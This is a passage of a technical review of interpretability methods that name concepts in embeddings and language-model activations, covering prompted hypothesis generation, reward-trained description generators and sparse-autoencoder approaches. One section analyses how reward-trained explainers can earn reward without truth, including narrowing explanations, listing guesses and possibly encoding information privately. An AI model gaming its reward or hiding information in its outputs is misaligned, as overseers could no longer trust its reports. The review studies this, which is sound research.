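In the first round, a language model writes a list of specific visual concepts, such as "bird wing color: red". CLIP scores every image on every concept by comparing the image's vector with the concept's, and a standard algorithm clusters the images by these scores. ITGC then rates the clustering without using any labels. The rating is the silhouette score, which compares an image's average distance *a* to the rest of its own cluster with its average distance *b* to the nearest other cluster:

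$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

An image with *a* = 1 and *b* = 4 gets 0.75, an image halfway between two clusters gets 0, and a negative value suggests the image is in the wrong cluster. In the next round, the language model receives all the earlier lists with their average scores and a prompt to "mutate and evolve" them into a list that scores higher. All model weights stay fixed throughout.

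On CUB-200, a set of images of 200 bird species, 46.7% of images were in the right cluster after one round, 50.3% after five and 57.9% after ten. Five more rounds brought no gain. CLIP got 51.4% when Zhao and Mac Aodha gave it the actual species names. They attribute the improvement across rounds to the language model learning which descriptions CLIP responds to. That is plausible, but the improvement could also come from having more attempts and more examples in the prompt. A run with the same history but with the scores hidden would show how much the scores contribute.

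The silhouette score is also weak feedback because the language model writes the concepts that ITGC uses to measure distances. Ten paraphrases of "red wings" might produce neat clusters and a high score while capturing nothing else about the birds. The accuracy figures suggest that nothing so drastic happened, but the score is an imperfect guide. When Zhao and Mac Aodha labelled 10% of the images and used accuracy on those as feedback instead, the result for birds rose to 59.9%, and the result for sorting simple objects by shape rose from 76.4% to 80.0%.

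Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, go further in that direction and use a target with a label for every input. Their October 2026 study looks for properties that make a test question difficult for language models. The labels come from the recorded answers of thousands of models, up to 5,000 per benchmark. A model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

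$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}},$$

and fitting this formula to all the answers gives a difficulty for each question. A model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, and if the question were two units harder, the same model would be right about 12% of the time.

In each round of the search for explanations, Gemini 3.1 Pro is given either five pairs of a hard and an easy question or a group of 20 hard and 20 easy ones, and proposes hypotheses about what distinguishes the hard questions from the easy ones. The sampling favours questions that earlier rounds used less, so that each round offers new contrasts. After the last round, a language model merges hypotheses that mean nearly the same thing, and another, Gemini 3.7 Flash, labels which hypotheses apply to which questions. Finally, Cui and colleagues fit a regression with an L1 penalty, the kind that keeps SpLiCE's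 descriptions short, on 100 random subsamples and keep the hypotheses that it selects most often.

This last step can detect redundant questions, which CQG-MBQA's quality rule can't. Two questions with different wording but nearly identical answers can both have a quality of 0.8, and the rule keeps both. In a regression that already includes one of them, adding the other barely improves the fit.

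On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, questions that require working out a rate or percentage were 2.0 units harder than the rest, as a teacher might expect. Another hypothesis, that the official answer is wrong, applied to only 1% of the test questions, but these were 3.7 units harder. That figure is rough, because the test questions were only part of GSM8K's 1,319 and 1% of them is a dozen at most. But few people listing reasons for difficulty would have included errors in the answer key. Cui and colleagues also had a language model edit questions to fit or violate a hypothesis. On GSM8K, edits meant to make questions harder lowered the average accuracy of a panel of models from 45% to 30%, and edits meant to make them easier raised it from 26% to 58%.

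An embedding doesn't include difficulty values, so a researcher applying this procedure to one would have to supply a target, such as each text's position along some direction in the space.

### The simplest variant

Another method does without the contrasts, the feedback and the target. A language model reads one document, or one part of a chat transcript, at a time and lists ten or twenty notable features, such as "corrects an earlier mistake" or "asks for a poem". An embedding model turns each phrase into a vector, a clustering algorithm groups the vectors, and a language model names each group based on a sample of its phrases. Guide Labs built its concept library from tags in much the same way.

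This recipe suits someone who has transcripts but no hypothesis. It works without access to the internals of the model that produced them, and it can reveal behaviour nobody thought to ask about. Its drawback is that the features aren't tested against a pattern they should explain. CQG-MBQA can reject a question that fails to separate two clusters, but a list of notable things has no such test, so its contents depend on what the language model picks out as notable.

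### Data or representation?

The main objection to prompted proposers is that they describe the data rather than the representation. The language model works from the texts or images themselves, so its questions can draw real, interesting and useful distinctions that the subject model's vectors don't encode at all.

Cui and colleagues found evidence of this problem. They predicted the difficulty of unseen GSM8K questions from the vectors of Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a recent text embedding model, and explained 20% of the variation. Their hypotheses alone explained 37%, and using both explained 18 points more than the vectors alone. So the hypotheses contain information that the regression could not extract from the vectors, though the vectors may still contain it, since the regression had at most 1,319 questions to learn from. On a set of logic puzzles, the vectors explained 53%, and the hypotheses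 added only about 5 points.

How far the objection applies depends on where an embedding enters each method.

| Method | What the candidates have to explain | Where an embedding enters |
|---|---|---|
| QA-Emb | Brain responses | Only as a rival predictor |
| CQG-MBQA | Membership in a cluster of AnglE vectors | Groups the texts, removes duplicate questions, supplies the answers |
| ITGC | Clusters that fit the user's criterion | CLIP scores each concept for each image |
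| Cui and colleagues' hypotheses | Measured difficulty | Finds near-duplicate hypotheses; also a rival predictor |
| Listing notable features | Nothing | Groups the descriptions |

A simple check is to imagine replacing the embedding model. QA-Emb's questions would stay the same. In the difficulty study and the listing of features, a few phrases might merge differently, but the embedding there represents the language model's own phrases and never the inputs, so the objection holds in full. These are methods for studying data. ITGC is a mixed case. Its final concepts are ones that CLIP can distinguish, so a different image model might well produce a different list. But the user chooses the criterion, so the list shows how well CLIP's vectors can serve the user's purpose, not what they mainly record.

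CQG-MBQA addresses the objection best, because AnglE determines which texts belong together and the language model has to explain the grouping. But the proposer receives very little of the information in the vector. It gets only the text's cluster, which is one of 5,000 and so carries at most about 12 bits, and which clusters are nearby. Anything that varies within clusters is lost. Suppose AnglE groups texts by topic, and half the texts in every cluster are phrased as questions. A linear probe might detect question form perfectly from the vectors, with an AUC of 1, but "Is the text phrased as a question?" would get a yes for half the positives and half the negatives, so its expected quality would be 0.

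The classifiers that supply CQG-MBQA's answers incidentally provide further evidence. They predict GPT-4o-mini's answers about a text from AnglE's vector alone, so they are probes, although with curved boundaries instead of flat ones. On held-out texts they matched 96% of its answers. Always answering no would have matched 88%, but the classifiers also found 97% of the yes answers, and 74% of their yes predictions were right. The answers to these questions are therefore largely present in AnglE's vectors. The figures pool all 9,614 questions, so the classifiers may do much worse on some of them.

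Sun and colleagues also tried two other embedding models in place of AnglE, and the sentence-similarity score dropped from 77.6 to 72.2 and 70.4. The choice of embedding matters, but the drop could come from worse questions, worse answers or both, because the same model is used to form the clusters and to answer the questions. Keeping the questions fixed and changing only the embedding model used by the classifiers would separate the two effects and show which of AnglE's questions can be answered from another model's vectors.

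## Training the generator with a reward

Zhao and Mac Aodha's clustering system showed a language model the scores of its earlier concept lists but did not change the model's weights. When the model started on a new set of images, those scores would have no effect on what it wrote. The alternative is to update the weights so that the generator becomes more likely to write whatever has scored well.

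The strongest argument for training the generator is that a fixed generator repeats itself. A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, tends to describe many photographs with the same phrases, such as "natural lighting" and "blurred green background". A filter can discard these phrases but can't add better ones. If the model writes a highly distinctive description once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 16 has a 0.16% chance of including one. Training can reach such descriptions in stages, because rewarding a slightly more specific description makes even more specific ones more likely in the next round.

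A rewarded generator also adapts to the subject model, since the scores come from the representation. If an embedding separates birds by their wing bars and ignores their eye colour, wing bars earn more, and the generator writes about them more often without anyone having noticed the pattern. (It still has to mention wing bars at least once. A phrase that never comes up never earns a reward.)

### From scores to training

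In reinforcement learning, a model tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Here the action is usually writing a description. Reinforcement learning requires only the description's score, which serves as the reward. Ordinary training would require calculating how a tiny change in the description changes the score, which isn't possible because words don't change by tiny amounts.

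Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces the scores with comparisons. For each input, it takes a preferred output $c_w$ and a rejected output $c_l$. Let $g(c)$ be the logarithm of how many times likelier the model in training is to write *c* than a frozen copy from before the training. DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(c_w) - g(c_l)\,]\big).$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the copy. The loss falls as the preferred output becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO was designed for human preferences, but a scoring rule can also determine which output is preferred.

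Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the reward values themselves. It samples several outputs for the same input and reinforces those whose rewards are above the group's average. For example, rewards of −0.2, −0.3 and −0.7 average −0.4, so GRPO makes the first two outputs more likely and the third less likely.

### An early case that generates pictures

*Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning* (Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) applies these ideas to image classifiers such as GoogLeNet. Its method, RLPO (reinforcement learning-based preference optimization), generates sets of pictures instead of phrases. The reward is a TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") score. RLPO computes a concept activation vector from the concept pictures and a set of random pictures. The score is the share of a class's test images for which a small step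 in the vector's direction would raise the classifier's output for that class. If the step would raise the zebra output for 70 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.70. The score measures whether the direction affects the output, while an AUC measures only whether the concept is readable.

For the zebra class, the search runs as follows:

1. A question-answering model looks at patches of zebra photographs and answers questions about their patterns, colours and backgrounds. Filtering leaves 20 keywords.
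2. A reinforcement-learning agent picks a keyword, and the image generator Stable Diffusion makes ten pictures from it, which RLPO splits at random into two groups.
3. Each group gets a TCAV score. If neither score exceeds 0.7, preference optimization adjusts Stable Diffusion towards the group with the higher score.
4. The agent receives a reward based on the higher score and picks again.

For GoogLeNet, the top three picture sets came from the keywords "stripes", "running" and "mud". The "running" pictures showed trees, which matched the background of the zebra photographs. When Taparia and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning engineers which sets mattered to the classifier, all chose "stripes" and some chose "mud", but most did not choose "running".

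A larger survey compared generated concepts with ones that earlier methods had cut out of the class's own photographs. Laypeople failed to recognise the generated concept as important 91.5% of the time, against 6.5% for the cut-out one. For experts, the figures were 65.5% and 10.5%. Taparia and colleagues take this as evidence that RLPO finds concepts people wouldn't think of. But the same result would also be expected if the generated pictures showed nothing coherent, and the survey can't rule that out.

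A test on a hair-colour classifier is easier to interpret. Female faces mattered more than male faces for the label "blonde", and the pictures that started from "male face" drifted towards men with long blonde hair.

It is hard to tell how much the agent itself contributes. Taparia and colleagues compared it with simpler rules for picking keywords, using entropy to measure how evenly each rule spread its choices. The agent scored highest, at 2.80, but picking keywords at random would score about 3.00, the maximum for 20 options. The keywords themselves matter a great deal, because replacing them with gibberish made the search very slow and produced mostly random pictures.

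### S²COPE, step by step

A set of pictures still needs a name. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, reward a generator that writes words. They trained it on 1,300 unlabelled photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal images:

1. The generator, Qwen3-VL-8B, writes 16 descriptions of each photograph, with the randomness of its sampling turned up to get variety. A description can contain several phrases.
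2. A frozen CLIP model scores each description by how much better it matches its own photograph than the others.
3. The 16 descriptions form 120 possible pairs. S²COPE keeps the 16 pairs with the largest difference in score.
4. DPO trains the generator to prefer the higher-scoring description in each pair.
5. The updated generator writes new descriptions, and the process repeats, for ten rounds in all.

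If $t_c$ is CLIP's vector for description *c*, $v_x$ its vector for photograph *x*, and *B* the batch of photographs, the reward is

$$R(c, x) = \log \frac{\exp(t_c \cdot v_x / \tau)}{\sum_{x' \in B} \exp(t_c \cdot v_{x'} / \tau)}.$$

The dot products are cosine similarities, and the temperature τ sets how much small differences between them count.

Take a batch of three photographs and τ = 0.1. A specific description has a similarity of 0.30 with its own photograph and 0.20 and 0.10 with the other two. Dividing by τ gives 3, 2 and 1, so the reward is log(e³ / (e³ + e² + e)) ≈ −0.41. A generic description has similarities of 0.28, 0.27 and 0.27 and gets about −1.03, close to the −1.10 for a description that fits all three equally well. The generic description therefore loses. It would lose even if all its similarities were 0.05 higher and it matched its own photograph better than the specific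 one did, because adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the reward unchanged. (Xiang and colleagues use τ = 0.07, which gives −0.26 and −1.01.)

Both parts of the reward were necessary. Without the comparison to other photographs, the generator wrote generic phrases and its accuracy levelled off early. Without the match to its own photograph, accuracy collapsed. Training on the pairs with the largest differences gave 83.5% accuracy on iNaturalist images, against 76.9% for the pairs with the smallest differences, where the ranking is mostly noise.

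To evaluate the trained generator, Xiang and colleagues froze it, had it describe each dataset's training images, and collected the phrases in a concept bank. They then represented each image as a list of its CLIP similarities to those phrases, and used a linear classifier to predict the image's class from the list. The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Best earlier method" is the best of four concept-based methods on each dataset.

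| Dataset | Best earlier method | Untrained generator | S²COPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (species) | 73.9 | 71.2 | 85.0 |
| CUB (birds) | 82.1 | 74.8 | 85.1 |
| Galaxy10 (galaxy shapes) | 53.6 | 54.1 | 66.5 |
| Gravity Spy (gravitational-wave data) | 83.1 | 60.8 | 83.6 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 71.0 | 65.3 | 79.3 |
| OrganCMNIST (CT images) | 78.9 | 68.1 | 91.4 |
| OrganMNIST3D (CT scans) | 65.2 | 58.4 | 70.2 |
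| FairFace (age from faces) | 53.5 | 50.6 | 59.0 |

The average gain over the best earlier method is 7.37 points. The gain over the untrained generator is 14.6 points, and this comparison is better evidence of the reward's effect because the two generators differ only in their training.

The CT results fit poorly with the idea that the generator adapts to its data. It improved by 23 points on OrganCMNIST, but its reward training had included only plants and animals, so it can't have learned from that training what distinguishes a liver from a kidney. More likely, it learned a general way to write specific, visible details in a form that CLIP responds to. That is useful, but different from discovering concepts peculiar to a dataset.

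### One CLIP model in two roles

The same CLIP model, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, supplies both the reward and the similarities in the evaluation, so training selects phrases that separate images in the same space used for the test. The earlier methods are also evaluated with this model, but none of them used it to train a generator. If the model wrongly associates "sticker" with red berries, the generator may learn to write "sticker", and this will help the classifier as much as a correct word would.

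One experiment suggests that this accounts for little of the gain. When a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, supplied the reward, accuracy on iNaturalist images rose from 69.2% to 82.3%, compared with 83.5% for the usual reward. But two CLIP models may well share mistakes. Ten volunteers, whose judgments don't depend on CLIP, preferred the trained generator's descriptions to the untrained one's 96% of the time. However, they saw only 39 images, which weren't a random sample, and they were told to treat information about the background as low quality, which counts against the phrases the untrained generator tends to write.

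A second problem is that some of the improvement could come from a larger bank, since the trained generator produces many more distinct phrases than the untrained one. CLIP's vectors here have 1,024 numbers, so similarities to 1,024 phrases with linearly independent vectors preserve everything in the image's vector, whatever the phrases mean, much as in Simhi and Markovitch's example of random names for the dimensions. Testing a bank of the same size filled with unrelated phrases would show how much of the improvement comes from size.

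How much the shared CLIP matters depends on the research question. CLIP should provide the reward when the goal is to learn what its embeddings record, since it is then the subject model. But finding out what is in the pictures requires a judge that was not used in training.

### The skin-lesion test

Xiang and colleagues also applied the trained generator to 29,967 photographs of skin lesions. Many of the benign lesions in this collection have a coloured calibration patch next to them, so a classifier can learn that a patch means "benign". Nobody told the generator about the patches, but it wrote phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch".

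They then used the phrases to remove 6,463 training images that seemed to contain a patch, and retrained the classifier. To test it, they pasted a patch onto images of malignant lesions that it had classified correctly. The patch caused errors in 74.9% of these images before the filtering and 59.9% afterwards.

This is a good example of how readable concepts can be useful, although an error rate of 60% is still very high. It is weaker evidence for training with a reward, because both error rates come from the same generator and concept bank. The 15-point drop therefore measures the effect of the filtering, and an untrained generator might have detected the patches too. The filtering also relied on labels, since Xiang and colleagues chose which groups of phrases to filter on by checking how well each one identified images from the set with patches.

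### Rewarding an explanation for what it activates

CLIP can't score descriptions of a language model's internal activations, so the reward has to come from somewhere else. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts with the unnamed features of a sparse autoencoder. It inserts a feature's vector into the early layers of a language model, which then writes an explanation directly instead of summarising the texts that activate the feature most.

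The explainer first learns to imitate existing explanations from Neuronpedia, a public site for such features. Then it writes six candidate explanations per feature. For each candidate *e*, another language model writes four short texts that fit it, and the subject model reads them. The score is the highest activation that any of the texts produces:

$$s(e) = \max_{t \in T_e} a_t,$$

where $T_e$ is the set of four texts and $a_t$ is the feature's activation on text *t*. The best candidate becomes the preferred output. The rejected one is normally the best of those that score at least 15% lower, so the explainer learns from near misses, whereas S²COPE uses the widest gaps. Two rounds of DPO follow.

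He and colleagues tested the explanations by having a language model write ten new sentences from each and counting how many produced at least half of the feature's highest recorded activation. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 58% of the sentences written from SAEExplainer's explanations did, compared with 56% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 34% for Neuronpedia's default ones. SAEExplainer scored highest in all six layers they compared, two from each of three models. But this measure is nearly the same as the reward used to train SAEExplainer, though the prompts differ.

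In a small but more independent test, three human annotators read an explanation and chose which of two real texts activated the feature. On average, they were right for 43.7 of 50 features with SAEExplainer's explanations, 40.7 with Claude's and 31 with Neuronpedia's default ones, where guessing would give 25. The improvement over the default explanations is clear, but the lead over Claude's is small.

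### Rebuilding an activation from text

SAEExplainer can only explain the features that an SAE has already found. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without the dictionary. Their method, developed at Anthropic, trains two language models together. The *verbalizer* receives an activation *h* and writes a text *z* of up to about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). The *reconstructor* sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. The verbalizer's basic reward is

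$$r(h, z) = -\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|_2^2,$$

where AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's attempt. The better the text allows the second model to recover the numbers, the higher the reward. For open models, GRPO trains the verbalizer, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression from the verbalizer's latest texts.

Both models start as copies of the subject model, which can't yet do either job, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train them on summaries Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage, the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations (always guessing the average activation would explain 0%). Reinforcement learning raises the figure to 60–80%.

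The verbalizer's texts helped to explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The texts kept mentioning Russian well before the answer began, and in one case before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. It's hard to think of a question that could have been listed in advance and would have led to these examples.

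Other tests checked whether the texts relate to what the subject model does. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the verbalizer's text for the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". This was changed to "mouse" throughout the text, related words were adjusted, and an activation was rebuilt from each version. Adding the difference between the two activations to the model changed the rhyme about half the time. In another test, automated investigators had to find out why a deliberately corrupted model behaved strangely. Those with access to a verbalizer could find the root cause without seeing any training data, and SAEs didn't reliably help. However, the verbalizer had started as a copy of the corrupted model, so its weights already contained the relevant knowledge.

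Many details in the verbalizer's texts are false. For example, it wrongly described a passage on Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle. Broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions in a passage were more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

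### Earning the reward without a true concept

None of these rewards pays for truth directly, so each leaves room for a generator to score well in some other way.

RLPO rewards the generator for pictures whose direction raises the classifier's output for a class. The generator can do this most simply by drawing the class itself, but a picture of a zebra doesn't help explain the zebra class. Partly for this reason, Taparia and colleagues stop adjusting Stable Diffusion once a score passes 0.7. Meaningless pictures can also score well. In a stability check on the GoogLeNet layer that RLPO uses, pictures of dots scored 0.00, and the random pictures on the other side of the boundary scored 1.00. The two scores are opposite by definition, because reversing a direction turns every increase into a decrease.

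S²COPE rewards the generator for descriptions that tell one photograph apart from the rest. A phrase about a scratch on the lens would do this well, and if CLIP's vector records the scratch, the phrase is also a true finding about the embedding. The more serious problem is that the reward discourages descriptions of what many photographs have in common. If a description fits *k* photographs equally well, its reward can't exceed −log *k*. Suppose 400 of the 1,300 photographs show birds. A perfect description of what the birds share gets at most −5.99, while one that fits a single photograph can approach 0. "Is it a bird?" may be the best question to ask about the embedding, but this reward pushes the generator away from it. A description that contains a false phrase can also earn a high reward if its other phrases fit, because CLIP scores the whole description at once.

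SAEExplainer rewards an explanation if just one text out of four activates the feature strongly. For a feature that responds to dogs in general but most strongly to the word "puppy", the explanation "the word puppy" would get a higher reward than "dogs", although it misses most of the texts that activate the feature. He and colleagues saw signs of this narrowing. When they let the explainer choose from ten candidates instead of two, its explanations produced activating sentences more often but became worse at describing how the feature affects the model's output. Listing several guesses in one explanation can also raise the reward, since only one of the four texts has to work. One of their showcase explanations names the Dart programming language, a file, a class and two further programming concepts. A sentence containing nearly all of them activated the feature far above its recorded maximum,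 but this doesn't show which of them the feature responds to.

The verbalizer is rewarded for text that the reconstructor can decode, whether or not a person can. In early experiments without the training on summaries, some runs began producing garbled text while the reconstructions improved. With that training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a private code. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. These checks would detect a code hidden in the exact wording, but not a false statement that improves the reconstruction. If naming the wrong king of the right dynasty leads the reconstructor to the right region of the space, the verbalizer is rewarded for the mistake, and a French translation would still contain it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting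 true claims damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the topic did more damage than deleting unrelated ones.

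## Finding structure in the representation first and naming it afterwards

The fourth approach finds directions or clusters in the vectors by calculation and uses words only to name them. It therefore doesn't share the limitation of a generator that learns from rewards, which has to write a phrase about wing bars before it can be rewarded for one.

If this works, the search can find concepts that nobody would have asked about. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), which argues for using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to discover unknowns, lists some features that an SAE learned from speeches in the US Congress. One responds to people named Katie or Kathryn. Few lists of political concepts would include that, and a language model reading 40 speeches would be unlikely to suggest it.

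Calculation can also use far more data, since a regression can use 100,000 vectors at once, while a prompted language model compares a few dozen texts. Finding the structure first partly answers the objection that prompted questions describe the data rather than the representation, because a direction computed from the vectors is a property of the vectors, whatever name it gets later. The direction may still not correspond to any concept, and the name may be wrong.

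### From a question to a direction and back

In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) combine the two orders. They describe a collection of texts with a small set of yes/no statements, such as "discusses the U.S. Election", and look for the set that best fits a statistical model of the collection. The model may sort the texts into clusters, follow changes over time or separate classes.

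Since gradient descent works by small adjustments and can't adjust a sentence, Zhong and colleagues replace the answer to a question *q* with a dot product:

$$a_q(x) \approx \tilde{q} \cdot e(x).$$

Here $e(x)$ is the text's embedding, scaled to length 1, and $\tilde{q}$ is a direction of length 1, which gradient descent can adjust. The procedure is:

1. Find the directions that best fit the statistical model.
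2. Take a sample of texts and sort them by their dot product with one of the directions.
3. Show the sorted list to a language model and ask what kinds of text tend to come later in it.
4. Have a language model answer each proposed question for the sample, and keep the five questions whose answers correlate best with the dot products.
5. Remove the least useful question from the set, find a new direction to replace it, and choose whichever of that direction's five candidates improves the fit most. Repeat this ten times.

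The eight sentences from the first section show how the naming works. If we ignore the scaling and suppose that step 1 selected the first number in each vector, the sorted list is penguins, train-free election question, train, horse, vaccines, dog bites, cats and exercise. The last four are all about health.

The answers to "Is it about health?" match the first number best, with a correlation of 0.91. The answers to "Is it about disease?" have a correlation of only 0.57, because the sentence on exercise and blood pressure has the highest first number but doesn't mention a disease. The questions about animals and question form both have a correlation of exactly 0.

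Zhong and colleagues tested the clustering version on five collections with known topics. They used the F1 score, which combines *precision* (the share of the texts picked out by a statement that belong to the topic) with *recall* (the share of the topic's texts that the statement picks out). A perfect match scores 1. Prompting a language model for statements averaged 0.27, and the full method averaged 0.64. A version that ignored the directions and tried five of the language model's candidates at random reached 0.56. Most of the gain over prompting therefore seems to come from testing candidates against the data and replacing weak ones, while using the directions adds about 0.08. The directions made no difference on AG News, which has four broad topics, but they raised the score from 0.31 to 0.45 on congressional bills with 21 topics.

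A low score isn't always a failure for someone studying the embedding. In DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, animals and plants are separate topics, but the closest learned statement for both was "a specific species of plant or animal". If the embedding places the two close together, the broader statement describes it better than the official topics do.

### HypotheSAEs

The directions in this method depend on the task, so a new task requires new ones. HypotheSAEs, which Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, finds its directions before it takes the task into account. Its aim is to explain what in a text predicts some target, such as whether people click on a headline:

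1. Train an SAE on the texts' embeddings. Movva and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model with 1,536 numbers per text and learned on the order of a thousand features. Their SAE keeps only the *k* largest entries for each text and sets the others to zero, which replaces the usual penalty on large entries.
2. Fit a regression with an L1 penalty that predicts the target from the features, and adjust the penalty until the desired number of features remains.
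3. Show GPT-4o ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and ask what distinguishes them. Do this three times, have GPT-4o-mini check each name on 200 texts, and keep the best.

The regression selects features, but the user receives names, and a predictive feature could have a useless name. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much the naming can lose. Let *Z* be 1 when the feature is active and $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the text has the named concept, and let the target *Y* lie between 0 and 1. The separation $S(Z)$ is the difference between the average of *Y* when *Z* is 1 and when it is 0, ignoring the sign. Then

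$$S(\hat{Z}) \ge S(Z) - \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[Z=0], \Pr[\hat{Z}=0])},$$

where precision is the share of texts with the concept that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that have the concept.

Suppose a feature is active in 10% of headlines, and those headlines beat a rival headline 30 percentage points more often than the others do. If the name has a precision and recall of 0.9, naming the feature can reduce this gap by at most 0.1/0.9, or about 11 points, so headlines with the named concept must win at least 19 points more often. At 0.7, the possible reduction is 33 points, which is more than the whole gap, so headlines with the named concept are not guaranteed to win more often at all. The check in step 3 doesn't measure this precision, because all 200 texts activate the feature at least weakly. A concept could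 therefore pass even if it is also common in texts where the feature is inactive. Movva and colleagues catch such cases later by having GPT-4o-mini look for the named concept in held-out texts and testing whether it still predicts the target.

They compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic clusters the embeddings and names the clusters. NLParam is Zhong and colleagues' method. HypoGeniC prompts a language model with labelled examples, then prompts it for new hypotheses about the examples it got wrong. The first three columns of the table show how many of 20 hypotheses were significant on held-out data. The brackets show the predictive performance of all 20, measured by AUC, or by the share of variance explained for Yelp. The last two columns show F1 scores for recovering five known topics.

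| Method | Headline clicks | Yelp ratings | Party of speaker in Congress | Wikipedia topics | Bill topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The topic columns are good evidence for finding structure first. The target there was a single label that was positive if a text belonged to any of the five topics. HypotheSAEs and BERTopic, which look for structure without using the target, did far better than the methods that start from it. BERTopic nearly matched HypotheSAEs on bills, so an SAE isn't always necessary when the concepts are topics. It did badly on headlines, where the important feature is often the wording, such as a question put directly to the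 reader.

The comparison on headlines is also the fairest of the first three, because every method had the full training set. On Yelp and Congress, HypotheSAEs learned from 200,000 and 114,000 texts, while NLParam and HypoGeniC got at most 20,000 because they need a language model's answer for every text, which would have cost too much on the full sets. HypoGeniC still predicted Yelp ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but its best hypotheses included "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which practically restates a low rating. The hypotheses from HypotheSAEs included specific problems, such as food poisoning and rude staff.

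To see whether the hypotheses were new, Movva and colleagues returned to the speeches in Congress. An earlier study of these speeches had listed 300 short phrases typical of one party or the other. Of 100 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs, 33 were significant, and 28 stayed significant after controlling for the phrases. For example, the list included "oil companies" as a Democratic phrase but didn't show whether the speakers were for or against them. The corresponding hypothesis is that the speech criticises oil companies.

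The method so far is used to study texts and targets. Someone who wants to know what the embedding itself records would skip the second step and name every feature. Without a target to test the names against, the check on 200 texts would have to be much stricter to catch bad ones.

### Known and unknown concepts

Several of the same researchers have since argued that SAEs are best at discovery. Peng and colleagues wrote *Position* after SAEs had done poorly in two large evaluations. One used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained on the original activations. The other used 500 concepts, and four simpler methods detected them better than SAEs did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than SAEs at making a model write about a given concept. Google DeepMind's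 interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority in response.

Peng and colleagues point out that in all of these tasks the researcher supplies the concept, whereas in the successful applications the concept is the result. They cite the study of headlines and earlier work at Anthropic, in which a feature for "rabbit" was active before a language model began the second line of a couplet. The verbalizer's text similarly mentioned a rabbit at that point. An "unknown" concept can be a familiar one, such as surprise, if the researcher doesn't know beforehand that it predicts clicks.

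They attribute part of the difference to the information an SAE's reconstruction loses from the original activation, which puts a classifier that uses the reconstruction at a disadvantage. This loss matters less for discovery because once a feature has a name, a researcher can check the concept directly in the texts and discard it if it fails.

The second part is persuasive, but the first part counts against discovery too, since an SAE can't reveal a concept that its features have lost. Different training runs can also produce different features, so there is no single correct dictionary to find. The definition of "unknown" also covers concepts supplied by a prompted language model, since the researcher didn't specify them. So the distinction explains why SAEs might do better at discovery than at detection, but not why they should do better at discovery than other methods. The main evidence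 for that advantage is the comparison in the table, which comes from largely the same team. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs may still prove useful for known concepts, and that some researchers consider those the more important problem.

### HARP

In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) ask whether such trained tools find anything that a search through stored examples would miss. They see an SAE as a lossy database, because training compresses a huge number of activations into a dictionary and discards the rest. Their alternative, HARP (Hypothesis-driven Agentic Retrieval and Probing), keeps the activations and searches them.

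To build the database, they ran about 3,900 documents from The Pile, a public collection of web pages, code, papers and other texts, through Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. For each of the 26 million tokens, they stored the activation at a layer about three-quarters of the way through the model and a snippet of the surrounding text. They subtracted the average activation from each one because the part common to all of them would otherwise dominate the search.

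The agent is another language model, GPT-4o-mini. It receives an activation to explain but never sees the text that produced it. It works as follows:

1. Retrieve about ten stored activations that are similar to the target, and read their snippets.
2. Form a hypothesis about what the snippets have in common, such as music.
3. Build a direction *u* for this concept, by averaging the activations that fit and subtracting the average of some that don't, or of none.
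4. Project the direction out of the target *a*. If *u* has length 1, the remainder is $a' = a - (u \cdot a)\,u$.
5. Search again with the remainder. If music still comes up, improve the direction, or use three to five directions for the concept. If it has gone, accept the concept and look for the next one.

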